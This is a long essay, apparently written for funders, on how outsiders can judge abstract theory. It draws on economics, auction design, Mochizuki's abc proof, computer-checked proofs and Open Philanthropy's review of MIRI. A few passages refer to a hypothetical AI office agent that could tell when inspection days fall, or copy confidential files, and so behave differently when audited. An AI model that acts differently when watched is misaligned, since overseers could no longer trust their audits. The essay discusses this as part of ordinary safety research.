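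E. Roy Weintraub used Lakatos's scheme to answer such critics in 1985. He described a "neo-Walrasian" research programme whose hard core includes the propositions that people have preferences, that they do the best they can within their constraints, and that economists should explain outcomes in terms of equilibrium. He thought the work that led to the 1954 proof had "hardened" this core by making its terms exact and showing that they were consistent. He argued that people should judge that work as mathematics, as Lakatos had judged the history of the formula about corners, edges and faces. In his account, tests against data belonged in the protective belt, where economists apply the core to subjects such as wages and education, and he thought some of this applied work was progressive.

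Weintraub's answer is reasonable as a reply to anyone who expected the existence proof to predict something. But it supports the theory only if the applied work succeeded because of the hardened core, and economists were using supply and demand to explain wages long before 1954. Rosenberg replied in 1986 that Lakatos's scheme offered economists little consolation, because their predictions had still not improved. Weintraub later gave up the scheme and wrote a different kind of history. Scarf's work in the 1960s on computing equilibrium prices may support Weintraub's case better. It drew on the same mathematics as the existence proofs, and economists built on it to estimate the effects of taxes and trade agreements.

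Theorists in AI alignment can make the same defence by saying they are clarifying what "agent" means and that predictions will come later. The officer could then ask them to name applied work that would fail if their definitions were wrong.

### How economists build a DSGE model

Central banks use macroeconomic models called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which people plan ahead ("dynamic") and random shocks keep disturbing the economy ("stochastic"). Many early versions treated all households as one, which avoided the problem that Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu had found. A single household's behaviour is much easier to determine, but no theorem shows that millions of different households will act like it.

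To build a simple one, an economist works out how much the household will spend at each interest rate, how firms set prices if they can change them only occasionally, and how the central bank sets the interest rate. The result is three equations:

x = E[x′] − (i − E[π′] − r)
π = 0.99E[π′] + 0.1x
i = 1.5π

Here x is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, π is inflation and i is the interest rate (both measured as differences from normal), and r is a shock to demand. E[x′] and E[π′] are what people expect x and π to be next quarter. The numbers are illustrative.

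Suppose demand jumps for one quarter, so that r = 1, and everyone expects conditions to return to normal the next quarter. Both expectations are then zero. Putting the second and third equations into the first gives x = 1 − 0.15x, so output is 0.87% above normal and inflation is 0.087 percentage points higher. If the bank reacted more strongly, with i = 5π, the figures would be 0.67% and 0.067. Central banks use larger models in this way to compare policies, explain past events and make forecasts. Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters built a well-known version with seven kinds of shock and estimated its parameters from seven series of American data.

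### The forecasting record

Central banks adopted these models partly because their forecasts compared well with those from statistical methods and the banks' own staff. Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, measured forecast quality in absolute terms and found that a standard DSGE model forecast inflation and economic growth very poorly. Statistical methods and expert judgement did equally badly, so matching them did not show that the models could forecast well.

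The poor forecasts do not show that the model was wrong. Edge and Gürkaynak studied forecasts from the Great Moderation, the calm period that began in the mid-1980s, when inflation varied little. If a central bank reacts strongly to every sign of inflation, the remaining changes in inflation should be mostly surprises, and the DSGE model itself implies that nobody could forecast them. But a wrong model could have the same implication, and Edge and Gürkaynak conclude that forecasts from those years are a poor way to judge models. An outsider would have been too impressed after seeing only that the models matched their competitors, or too harsh after seeing only the poor forecasts.

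The 2008 financial crisis was a harder test, and DSGE modellers did not predict it. Most of the standard models had no banks that could fail. Modellers have since added financial markets, and the New York Fed's model forecast the slow recovery about as accurately as private forecasters did. In Lakatos's terms, adding financial markets repaired the protective belt after the event, although the later forecasts were made before the outcomes were known.

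### Romer, Blanchard and the defenders

Paul Romer, an American economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2018, attacked the models in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*, circulated in 2016. He wrote that he had watched "more than three decades of intellectual regress". His main complaint concerned the identification problem, the difficulty of working out causes when everything affects everything else. Records of coffee prices and sales, for example, show only where supply and demand met each month. If both keep shifting, an economist can't tell from the records how buyers respond to price without making further assumptions.

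Earlier economists stated such assumptions openly, but Romer argued that DSGE modellers bury them in a long derivation from the behaviour of households and firms. Angry Bear's *Paul Romer on "The Trouble With Macroecomics"* quotes his parody of the method: "Assume A, assume B, … blah blah blah". The modeller then announces a proof of what earlier economists had assumed. Romer also compared the models' unexplained shocks to phlogiston, the imaginary substance that chemists once used to explain fire.

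Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, published his own criticisms the same year. He thought that the models made unappealing assumptions about consumers and prices, that the methods of estimating them were unconvincing, and that their builders should be less "imperialistic" towards other approaches. But he still thought the models were central to the future of macroeconomics, and called them "seriously flawed" but "eminently improvable". A policymaker would therefore have been wrong to treat his criticisms as support for Romer's position.

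The best-known defence came from Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2017), in *On DSGE Models*. They argued that economists cannot experiment on real economies and that "the only place that we can do experiments" is in DSGE models. But an experiment in a model, unlike one on an economy, can only reveal what the modeller's assumptions imply. An early draft called people who dislike the models "dilettantes", and the economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion (2017), thought this was terrible marketing. The abstract of the version published in 2018 makes the more modest claim that the models are the "leading tool" for openly weighing the effects of a policy. Christiano and colleagues point out that most other economists and policymakers also failed to predict the crisis.

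The two sides agree about more than their tone suggests. Christiano and colleagues accept that data on the whole economy cannot separate many DSGE models that give different answers to the same policy question. To tell these models apart, they propose using data on individual households and firms, such as how often shops change their prices. The main disagreement is over whether such data support the assumptions that matter. Narayana Kocherlakota, a former president of the Minneapolis Fed who had worked in this tradition, doubted that they do. He wrote in *Methodology Specifics* (2016) that the models have many key assumptions about behaviour "that have little or no empirical grounding". His opinion deserves extra weight because he was criticising his own side.

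Central banks still used DSGE models as a standard tool in 2025 and 2026, usually alongside others. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, reviewed forecasting at the Bank of England in 2024 and advised it to replace or thoroughly overhaul its main DSGE model. After some forty years, economists are still changing the central assumptions of these models. Many researchers now build versions with rich and poor households instead of a single typical one. In 2025 Benjamin Moll, a leader in that work, argued that these versions assume people make impossibly complicated forecasts, and that economists should stop assuming everyone predicts future prices as well as the model allows.

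### Mathiness

Romer had begun his campaign a year earlier with a narrower charge, in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (Romer, 2015). He coined "mathiness" for work that mixes words and symbols as real theory does but "leaves ample room for slippage" between them. In a well-made theory, a word such as "capital" refers to one variable in the equations and to things people can count, such as machines. Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott had added an input called "location" to a model of production, and Romer objected that it had no unit of measurement and referred to nothing anyone could observe. They assumed that a country's supply of location was proportional to its population, so he asked, as anyone could, whether one more 70-year-old retiree adds as much of it as one more 5-year-old.

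Mathiness is different from an ordinary mistake. Romer found a slip in a proof by Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate and his former adviser, but didn't call it mathiness, since anyone who does mathematics makes such slips. He was more worried that no colleague, referee or editor had noticed it. He argued that if readers waste too much time on papers whose words and symbols don't match, they will stop checking any mathematics, and authors will then have no reason to get it right.

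His most detailed example is a claim in Lucas and Moll's *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (2014). In their model, an economy grows because people meet others who are more productive and copy them. Copying alone can't sustain growth forever unless there is always someone better to copy, so Lucas and Moll assumed that productivity had no upper limit among the people alive at the start. They admitted that, taken literally, this means "all knowledge already exists at time 0". For readers who found that hard to accept, they offered an alternative in which knowledge is limited at first but new ideas arrive "at arbitrarily low frequency". They called the two versions "observationally equivalent".

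In the simplest form of the alternative, people meet others at a rate α and come across new ideas at a rate β. If F is the share of people whose productivity is below some level z, and G is the share of new ideas below that level, then

dF/dt = −αF(1 − F) − βF(1 − G).

The first term describes copying and the second describes innovation. Suppose that everyone starts with a productivity of 1, that a share 1/z² of new ideas are better than z, and that α = 0.04, so each person meets someone about once every 25 years. The economy will then eventually grow at 2% a year. The table gives approximate growth rates at three dates.

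| Chance that a person finds a new idea in a year (β) | Growth in year 300 | Growth in year 600 | Growth in year 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 in a million | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.02% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.00002% | 1.2% | 2.0% |

Good ideas spread like an infection, so making them a thousand times rarer delays growth by only about 170 years. Lucas and Moll were reading along the rows. However small β is, growth reaches 2% in the end, and they concluded that the frequency of innovation "does not affect the growth rate". Romer read down the columns. Whichever year someone chooses, growth in that year is close to zero if β is small enough. If g(β, T) is the growth rate in year T, then

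lim(β→0) lim(T→∞) g(β, T) = 2%, but lim(T→∞) lim(β→0) g(β, T) = 0.

Romer states the second result in an appendix and proves it in a separate comment on his website. He plots growth in year 300, which falls from nearly 2% to nearly zero as β shrinks. In the other version of the model, with no upper limit on productivity, growth that year is close to 2%. People have to measure growth at a particular date, so they could easily tell the two economies apart.

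Romer says that he and others told Lucas and Moll about this before publication, and that the two kept the passage. Lucas and Moll do answer the objection in the published paper, eighteen pages after the claim, where they explain that by "observational equivalence" they mean that the versions behave identically in the very long run. Their statement is correct under that definition. But economists normally use the phrase for theories that no available data can separate, as Christiano and colleagues do when discussing DSGE models, so a reader who knew only the usual meaning would have been misled.

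Other economists and bloggers disagreed about how much it mattered. One blogger, in Information Transfer Economics (2015), turned the charge back on Romer by asking who lives in an economy that never has innovation. The table partly supports this objection, since the two versions look different in year 300 only if new ideas are extraordinarily rare. Lucas and Moll would have avoided the criticism if they had written "low" instead of "arbitrarily low". In an exchange that Romer reprinted in *Feynman Integrity*, Luis Garicano, an economist who admired Lucas, agreed that the authors should have explained the point transparently, but added that Lucas had earned his trust through a lifetime of clear writing. Romer answered that no record of achievement exempts a paper from scrutiny.

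Romer also suspected that Lucas and others were using mathiness to defend models of perfect competition, in which no firm can set its own price. He was a party to the dispute, having argued for decades that firms develop new ideas because they can profit from some control over them. The economist Joshua Gans, who was sympathetic to Romer, pointed out in Digitopoly's *Mathiness* (2015) that Lucas and Moll still favoured taxes to encourage learning, which would mean intervening in markets. Outside macroeconomics, Gans suspected that mathiness had less to do with politics than with competition for space in the top journals. The evidence for a mismatch between words and symbols is much stronger than the evidence for anyone's motive.

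In *Needs More Math Needs More Cowbell*, Romer proposes that economists dismiss a mathematical theory unless the author presents it clearly enough for readers to see what the mathematics adds and to check a few places where the words are supposed to match it. The officer could pay a mathematician to spend a day on such checks. She would choose the three or four sentences in the proposal that matter most to her, then ask the mathematician which theorem each one depends on and whether its words have their usual meaning in that theorem.

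### Auctions and kidney exchange

For most of the twentieth century the American government gave away licences to use radio frequencies, first after hearings and later by lottery. In 1993 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to hold auctions. Auctioning the licences was difficult because a telephone company may want a licence for one region only if it can also get the neighbouring ones. If the government sells licences one at a time, bidders must guess what the later ones will cost.

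The FCC chose a design based on proposals by economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee. It offered all the licences at once, in rounds, and kept bidding open on every licence until nobody would raise any bid. Bidders could see the prices and switch to another licence if one became too expensive. Everyone would prefer to wait and watch, so the theorists added an "activity rule", under which companies that did not bid enough in the early rounds lost the right to bid later. The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million in 47 rounds. Similar licences fetched similar prices, as the theorists had intended. High revenue alone would have proved little about the design, because the licences were valuable and another design might have raised as much.

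Auction theory had also failed in public. In 1990 New Zealand sold licences by a method that works well in theory, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The theorem behind the method was correct, but there were too few bidders and no minimum price. One company that had bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6, and newspaper readers could see that something had gone wrong.

The American auctions had faults too. Bidders learned to send each other messages in the last digits of their bids. In a 1996–97 auction, US West wanted a rival to stop bidding in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378, so it placed bids ending in 378 that raised the price of licences the rival wanted elsewhere. The FCC later made bidders choose from a list of round amounts.

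Matching theorists had a similar success with kidneys. Many people who need a transplant have a relative who is willing to donate but has the wrong blood or tissue type. Suppose that Ann's donor can give only to Bob, Bob's donor only to Carol, and Carol's donor only to Ann. No two pairs can swap, but all three patients can get a kidney if the pairs trade in a circle. In 1974 Lloyd Shapley and Scarf studied how people could trade houses in this way, and in 2004 Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver adapted their solution to kidneys.

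Surgeons told the economists that their proposal was not practical as it stood. Hospitals performed all the operations in an exchange at the same time so that no donor could back out after their relative had received a kidney, and a three-way exchange needs six operating rooms. The economists worked out the best system that used only two-way swaps, and later showed how much three-way exchanges would add. They and the surgeons set up an exchange in New England. Doctors had already arranged a few swaps before the economists became involved, but the theory helped them find many more. By the early 2020s American hospitals were performing about a thousand of these transplants a year.

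### What outsiders could have seen

By 1994 an outsider with no mathematics could have noticed several differences between auction design and the other two kinds of theory. Each auction was over within months, and anyone could see whether the licences had sold. Economists could also try the rules on a small scale first, which nobody can do with the general equilibrium of a whole economy. Charles Plott and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology paid volunteers to bid in laboratory versions of the spectrum auction, and the kidney researchers ran simulations based on the characteristics of real patients.

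Telephone companies also had money at stake and hired theorists to advise them. Milgrom and Wilson worked for Pacific Bell, and McAfee worked for AirTouch. This was evidence that the companies found the theory useful, but not that the resulting rules were good for the public. The historian Edward Nik-Khah has argued that the companies' interests shaped the auction more than game theory did. Theorists also could not deduce the whole design from theorems. They drew on experiments and experience as well, and changed the rules when bidders found ways round them.

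The most important difference is that an auction designer can set the rules to match the model's assumptions. A macroeconomist has to find out how millions of people form expectations, but an auctioneer decides what bidders can see and when they can bid. When bidders violated the FCC's assumptions by using coded bids, the FCC changed the bidding form. The designer still has to guess what bidders want and how many will turn up, which is what New Zealand got wrong.

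None of this would have helped a funder in 1961, when William Vickrey published the first major theoretical analysis of auctions, or in 1974, when Shapley and Scarf wrote about how people could trade houses. Both analyses looked as remote from practice as general equilibrium theory did, and each took about thirty years to prove useful. A funder who approved only theories with a working application would have rejected them.

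Some alignment research may be closer to auction design than to macroeconomics, because developers control much of an AI system's surroundings. The company that audits its office agent could stop the logging software from revealing which days are inspection days. If the agent had no other clue, the theorist's first and simplest model would correctly describe what the agent can see. Developers are less able to make a theory of a trained network's internal workings hold, because they choose the training but do not write the resulting network.

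## Mathematics: Mochizuki's proof and computer-checked proofs

Physicists and economists have argued mainly about whether sound mathematics describes the world. In one long dispute, number theorists disagree only about whether the mathematics is correct. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers whose meaning nobody disputes, and specialists still disagree about whether he has proved it. In November 2026, by contrast, mathematicians certified in a day a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read in full.

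### The abc conjecture

Let a and b be positive whole numbers with no common factor greater than 1, and let c be their sum. Let d be the product of the primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime used once. For 4 + 11 = 15, d is 2 × 11 × 3 × 5 = 330, much larger than c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the only primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6, which is smaller than c. A more extreme case is 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343. Here b is 3¹⁰ × 109 and c is 23⁵, so d is only 2 × 3 × 109 × 23 = 15,042.

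Infinitely many sums have c greater than d. The conjecture, as stated in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012), is that for every ε > 0 only finitely many sums have c > d^(1+ε). If ε is 0.5, the sum with 23⁵ is one such sum, because d^1.5 is about 1.8 million.

Mathematicians care about the conjecture because it would imply many other results. Suppose that c is always less than d², a stronger version that many of them also believe. If aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, the primes that divide aⁿ, bⁿ and cⁿ are the same ones that divide a, b and c, so d is at most abc, which is less than c³. Then cⁿ < d² < c⁶, so n must be less than 6. This would prove Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent from 6 upwards in a few lines, whereas Andrew Wiles needed more than a hundred pages to prove the whole theorem.

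### The proof and the objection

Mochizuki released four papers, more than 500 pages in total, on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Project LANA (2026), an international group of mathematicians trying to check the theory by computer, describes why others struggled. The papers were long, full of new terms such as "Hodge theater" and "Theta-link", and dependent on years of Mochizuki's earlier work. His colleagues ran seminars and wrote surveys, and from 2015 there were international workshops in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford. Many outside experts still could not tell which steps they would have to check.

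In very simplified form, Mochizuki's strategy is to attach a quantity h to each sum and prove that Nh ≤ h + C, where N is greater than 1 and C is a small allowance for error. Then h would be at most C/(N − 1). If N were 11 and C were 50, for example, h could not exceed 5. To get the inequality, he links two copies of arithmetic so that the Nth power of a number in one copy corresponds to the number itself in the other. Taking powers preserves multiplication but not addition: 2² × 3² = 6², but 2² + 3² is not 5². The link therefore carries over only part of arithmetic, and he has to reconstruct enough of the rest to compare sizes.

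In March 2018 Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal that summer, and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded that the proof breaks down at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, where the inequality is supposed to appear. They followed the theory's copies of the number line round a loop and found that the two routes disagreed. One route multiplies by 1 and the other by an average of square numbers, such as (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25)/5 = 11. If the allowance for error has to absorb that factor, 11h ≤ h + C becomes 11h ≤ 11h + C, which is true for every h and so puts no limit on h. They thought that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy".

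Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had merged objects that his theory uses labels to keep apart, and so had refuted their own simplification of the theory. In the comments on Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025), James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, compares the labels to running the two sides of a faulty line of code on separate computers, so that no error message appears. In Boyd's view, Scholze and Stix simply ran the whole line on one computer.

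A journal run by Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in 2021. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Most of the critics did not change their minds.

### Signals before a verdict

By 2017 an outsider could have noticed that few people outside Mochizuki's circle could use his methods. Most of those explaining the theory worked at his institute or closely with it. Difficulty and isolation do not explain this. Grigori Perelman also worked alone, and the papers he posted in 2002 and 2003 on the Poincaré conjecture were terse, but three separate teams had written out his proof in detail within about three years.

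Mochizuki's defenders say that the theory takes unusually long to learn. Fesenko (2016), in *Fukugen*, admits that studying it "has proved challenging". Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, describes a vicious cycle in which people will not study the theory seriously until they are confident that it is right, and cannot become confident without studying it. This may explain why most number theorists never tried. It is a less convincing explanation for those who did try, especially the members of LANA, a group that includes Hoshi and has held repeated week-long meetings.

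The theory had also solved no well-known smaller problem on the way to abc. Mochizuki's supporters could point to his record. In the 1990s he had proved an important conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck's in anabelian geometry, the field IUT draws on. That was a good reason to take his announcement seriously, but other specialists had been able to follow the earlier proof. In 2022 Mochizuki, Fesenko and three colleagues published more precise versions of the inequality and used them to give a new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Those results depend on Corollary 3.12, so they can't be evidence for it. Boyd hopes that anabelian geometers will find uses for some of the techniques whatever happens to the abc proof, much as Tait's tables of knots remained useful after physicists abandoned the vortex atom.

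From 2018 outsiders could also see how Mochizuki responded to a specific objection. An anonymous mathematician, commenting on Woit's post, reports pointing out eight to ten serious errors in other people's papers over ten years. The authors typically resisted for a couple of days, agreed there was a gap, and spent a few months trying to fix it. Wiles acknowledged the gap that a referee found in his 1993 proof, and repaired it with Richard Taylor about a year later. Mochizuki has never accepted that there is a gap. If his critics really did attack an argument he had not made, he had nothing to repair, but he could still have written out the disputed step so that a sceptical expert could follow it. Eight years later, many of LANA's members could not follow it.

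An outsider who knew all this had good reason not to rely on the proof, but no reason to think the conjecture was false.

### Attempts to settle the dispute by computer

A proof checker is a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the checker that most mathematicians now use, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This is like checking that every move in a recorded chess game was legal, which doesn't require understanding why the players made those moves.

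Mathematicians have used such programs to settle doubts about their own work. In 1998 Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work the referees were only 99% certain it was right, so he organised a formal proof, which his team completed in 2014. In 2020 Scholze asked Lean's users to check a theorem of his own because he was not quite sure of it, and they finished in 2022.

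Two leaders of that effort, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, are now core members of LANA. Before Lean could check Corollary 3.12, they and their colleagues had to state the argument for it exactly, which proved to be the hard part. For example, Mochizuki's argument relies on certain objects being "linked". LANA's members point out that if this means only that the objects have the same structure, it is trivially true of any two objects of that kind.

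By February 2026, the Project LANA team had reduced the problem to a single equation, which holds if two different constructions can produce the same map. In their July report, they agree with Scholze and Stix that the loop does not close and that forcing it to close would ruin the proof. However, they think Mochizuki's argument depends on their equation rather than on the loop. They call the equation "not manifestly false" but cannot prove it. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the team is suspending judgement and does not rule out a real gap.

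Mochizuki has started a separate effort. His *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) argues for using Lean, and by April 2026 his group had written what he calls "skeletal" code for the last part of the argument. He values Lean more for communicating the theory than for verifying it, and he places the work early in the first of five stages. LANA's members welcome the code but say that it still contains many black boxes, which are parts it assumes without proof. If the disputed equation is inside one of them, Lean can confirm only that the corollary follows from the equation, and LANA's members already believe that it does.

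Another mathematician, Kirti Joshi, says Mochizuki's argument has a gap that his own theory fills, but neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepts this.

Formalising the proof in Lean could vindicate Mochizuki, but a failed attempt would not refute him. Timothy Chow, another commenter on Woit's post, explains that Mochizuki can always blame the people who tried. Only a formal disproof of the abc conjecture would rule out his claim, and hardly anyone expects one.

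### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of the prime numbers. It says that, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only at complex numbers with real part ½. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reported that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a traditional paper.

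The next day Lean's users and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main library, certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes their checks. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. This guarded against faults in Lean itself, whose kernel had recently had a bug of a kind that could make it accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker took 28 minutes. He also found that the proof relied on only three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption.

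People still had to check that the statement meant what it was supposed to mean. This was easy here because the statement is two lines long and experts had already examined the definitions behind it. Loeffler and Stoll had described the statement the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They had also used the underlying theory to prove a famous nineteenth-century theorem about primes, which would have been difficult if the definitions had been wrong.

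Nobody had to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude, and a sceptic with a large enough computer could repeat the checks. The checkers are much closer to Goldman's independent witnesses than a group of Mochizuki's colleagues would be. Mathematicians now have the confidence that Mochizuki says people need before they will study a difficult theory, and they can try to work out what the new ideas are.

### What people must still inspect

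Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, warns in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that the phrase "checked in Lean" can mislead. He gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and is accepted by Lean as a meaningful statement. It is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No one could prove this version, but other mistakes produce a statement that is easier to prove than the one its author intended.

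OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that the code proved these theorems, but a hurried reader could easily have assumed so.

Definitions can take far longer to inspect than the statement that uses them. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. To be sure that it proves the right theorem, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who had done so carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A wrong entry in the list would probably have made the theorem false. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, announced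 a public registry to help non-experts with questions such as whether each formal statement matches its description in words.

In December 2026, Alpöge announced that he and an anonymous colleague had proved the abc conjecture, along with many other results, "heavily heavily using Claude". *Levent Alpöge* (Hunt, 2026) reports that they released 41 Lean files containing statements but no complete proofs. In place of each proof is the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept the statement for the time being. Haberler's *Anthropic matematikçisi Levent Alpöge, Claude'la abc sanısını çözdüklerini iddia etti* (2026) reported on 8 December that the proofs were still unpublished. If the proofs are published and pass the same checks as the Riemann proof, they will settle the conjecture, but they won't show that Mochizuki had proved it in 2012, because a faulty argument can have a true conclusion.

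### Machine-checked proofs in a grant proposal

The programme officer could ask her applicants for Lean proofs of their main theorems. AI systems can now write much of the code. Trying to formalise a proof can expose an error before anyone relies on the result, and might have done so for a proof about "natural latents" that alignment researchers later withdrew. With Lean proofs, she would no longer need a specialist to check every step, or have to judge from the applicants' reputations whether a mistake was unlikely.

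She would still need a mathematician to read the definitions, because most alignment theorists use new ones that Mathlib's reviewers have never examined. Suppose the applicants define a "well-audited agent" and, by mistake, require the probability of an inspection to be greater than 1. No agent satisfies the definition, so any statement about all well-audited agents is true, and Lean will accept a proof that they never copy confidential files. The mathematician could catch this by asking for an example of an agent and a Lean proof that it meets the definition.

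Even when the definitions are sensible, a machine check shows only that a proof is correct. Lean would accept the proofs in both of the theorist's models of the office agent, although the first model does not fit the company's situation and nobody can yet apply the second. Machine checking can make correctness easy to establish, but the officer would still have to ask other people about fit and usefulness.

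## Agent foundations: Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) faced a decision much like the programme officer's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wanted to expand its work on agent foundations, and few people outside MIRI could judge the quality of that work. Open Philanthropy commissioned an extensive review, made a smaller grant than MIRI could have used, and published its reasons. Ten years later, anyone can compare the reviewers' expectations with what happened.

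### What MIRI was looking for

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a computer search for a circuit that would produce a regular electrical signal. The search found a circuit that worked as a crude radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, use this example to argue that testing will not be enough to make very capable AI safe, because it may find strategies that its testers never imagined. They wanted developers to be able to state exactly what problem a system should solve and explain why the system would still solve that problem outside the test environment.

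MIRI compared the theory of AI to the theory of computer chess before 1950. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could do it in principle, by listing every possible move, every reply to each move, and so on to the end of the game, then working backwards. No computer can finish that calculation, but it gives programmers an exact idea of what their practical shortcuts approximate. MIRI wanted a similar description for intelligence in general, and called this goal "highly reliable agent design".

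MIRI's researchers divided the goal into four topics: how an agent can learn about a world that includes the agent itself; how it should make decisions, for example when it plays a game against an exact copy of itself; how it should reason about logical consequences it has not had time to work out; and how it can trust a more intelligent successor whose choices it cannot predict.

### Logical induction

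MIRI's best-known theorem concerns logical consequences that nobody has worked out yet. Standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about them. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners have limited time and need sensible probabilities before they finish the calculation.

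*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if true and nothing if false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. The reasoner must buy or sell at the prices it posts. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one at a time, which settles the bets.

Suppose a computer program will take years to run and then print a single number. The reasoner prices "the program will print 0" at 70 cents and "the program will print 1" at 60 cents. A trader sells one share of each for a total of $1.30. Both statements can't be true, so she will pay out at most $1 and make at least 30 cents without knowing anything else about the program. If the reasoner makes the same mistake about one program after another, her profits will grow without limit.

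A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit in this way. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter paper by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), states the condition roughly as follows: no trading strategy can earn unlimited profits if it risks only a limited loss and a computer can work it out in polynomial time. "Polynomial time" means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Traders may still make some money, and the reasoner may make many mistakes, but it can't keep making a kind of mistake forever if an efficient trader could spot it.

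The same condition makes the reasoner learn frequencies. If it priced a share in "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for every digit, a trader could sell it a share, wait for someone to calculate the digit, and then sell another. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, as mathematicians believe, she would make about 40 cents a share on average. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, unless some trader finds an efficient way to predict the digits.

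Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can meet the condition. For any trader, there are prices at which that trader will not want to trade. Each day, their algorithm combines more traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader will not want to trade. They also listed 17 properties that people had wanted such a reasoner to have. They designed the algorithm to have only two of these (a computer can run it, and efficient traders can't exploit it) and proved that ten more follow. This is some evidence that they had found a natural definition, though they knew which properties they wanted when they looked for it.

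The guarantees apply only in the long run, so a logical inductor could assign inaccurate probabilities to claims about the first billion programs and still satisfy the definition. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy reviewed five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. The first was a paper on programs that check proofs about other proof-checking programs. The second was Vanessa Kosoy's unfinished draft about approximate answers to hard computations. The third and fourth, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, were about assigning probabilities to statements before anyone can check them. The fifth was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and asked Open Philanthropy to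 keep confidential.

Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them read each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers. MIRI presented logical induction in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research and how it might make AI safer. The advisers and staff then discussed everything at a day-long meeting.

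Open Philanthropy asked its external reviewers and its technical advisers different questions. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reproduces an email in which the foundation explained that the external reviewers would judge the reasoning, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and what the results added to the understanding of reasoning. The technical advisers would judge how much the work advanced MIRI's own plan and how much it would help with AI risk. This division was sensible, because a professor who can judge a proof may know little about AI safety.

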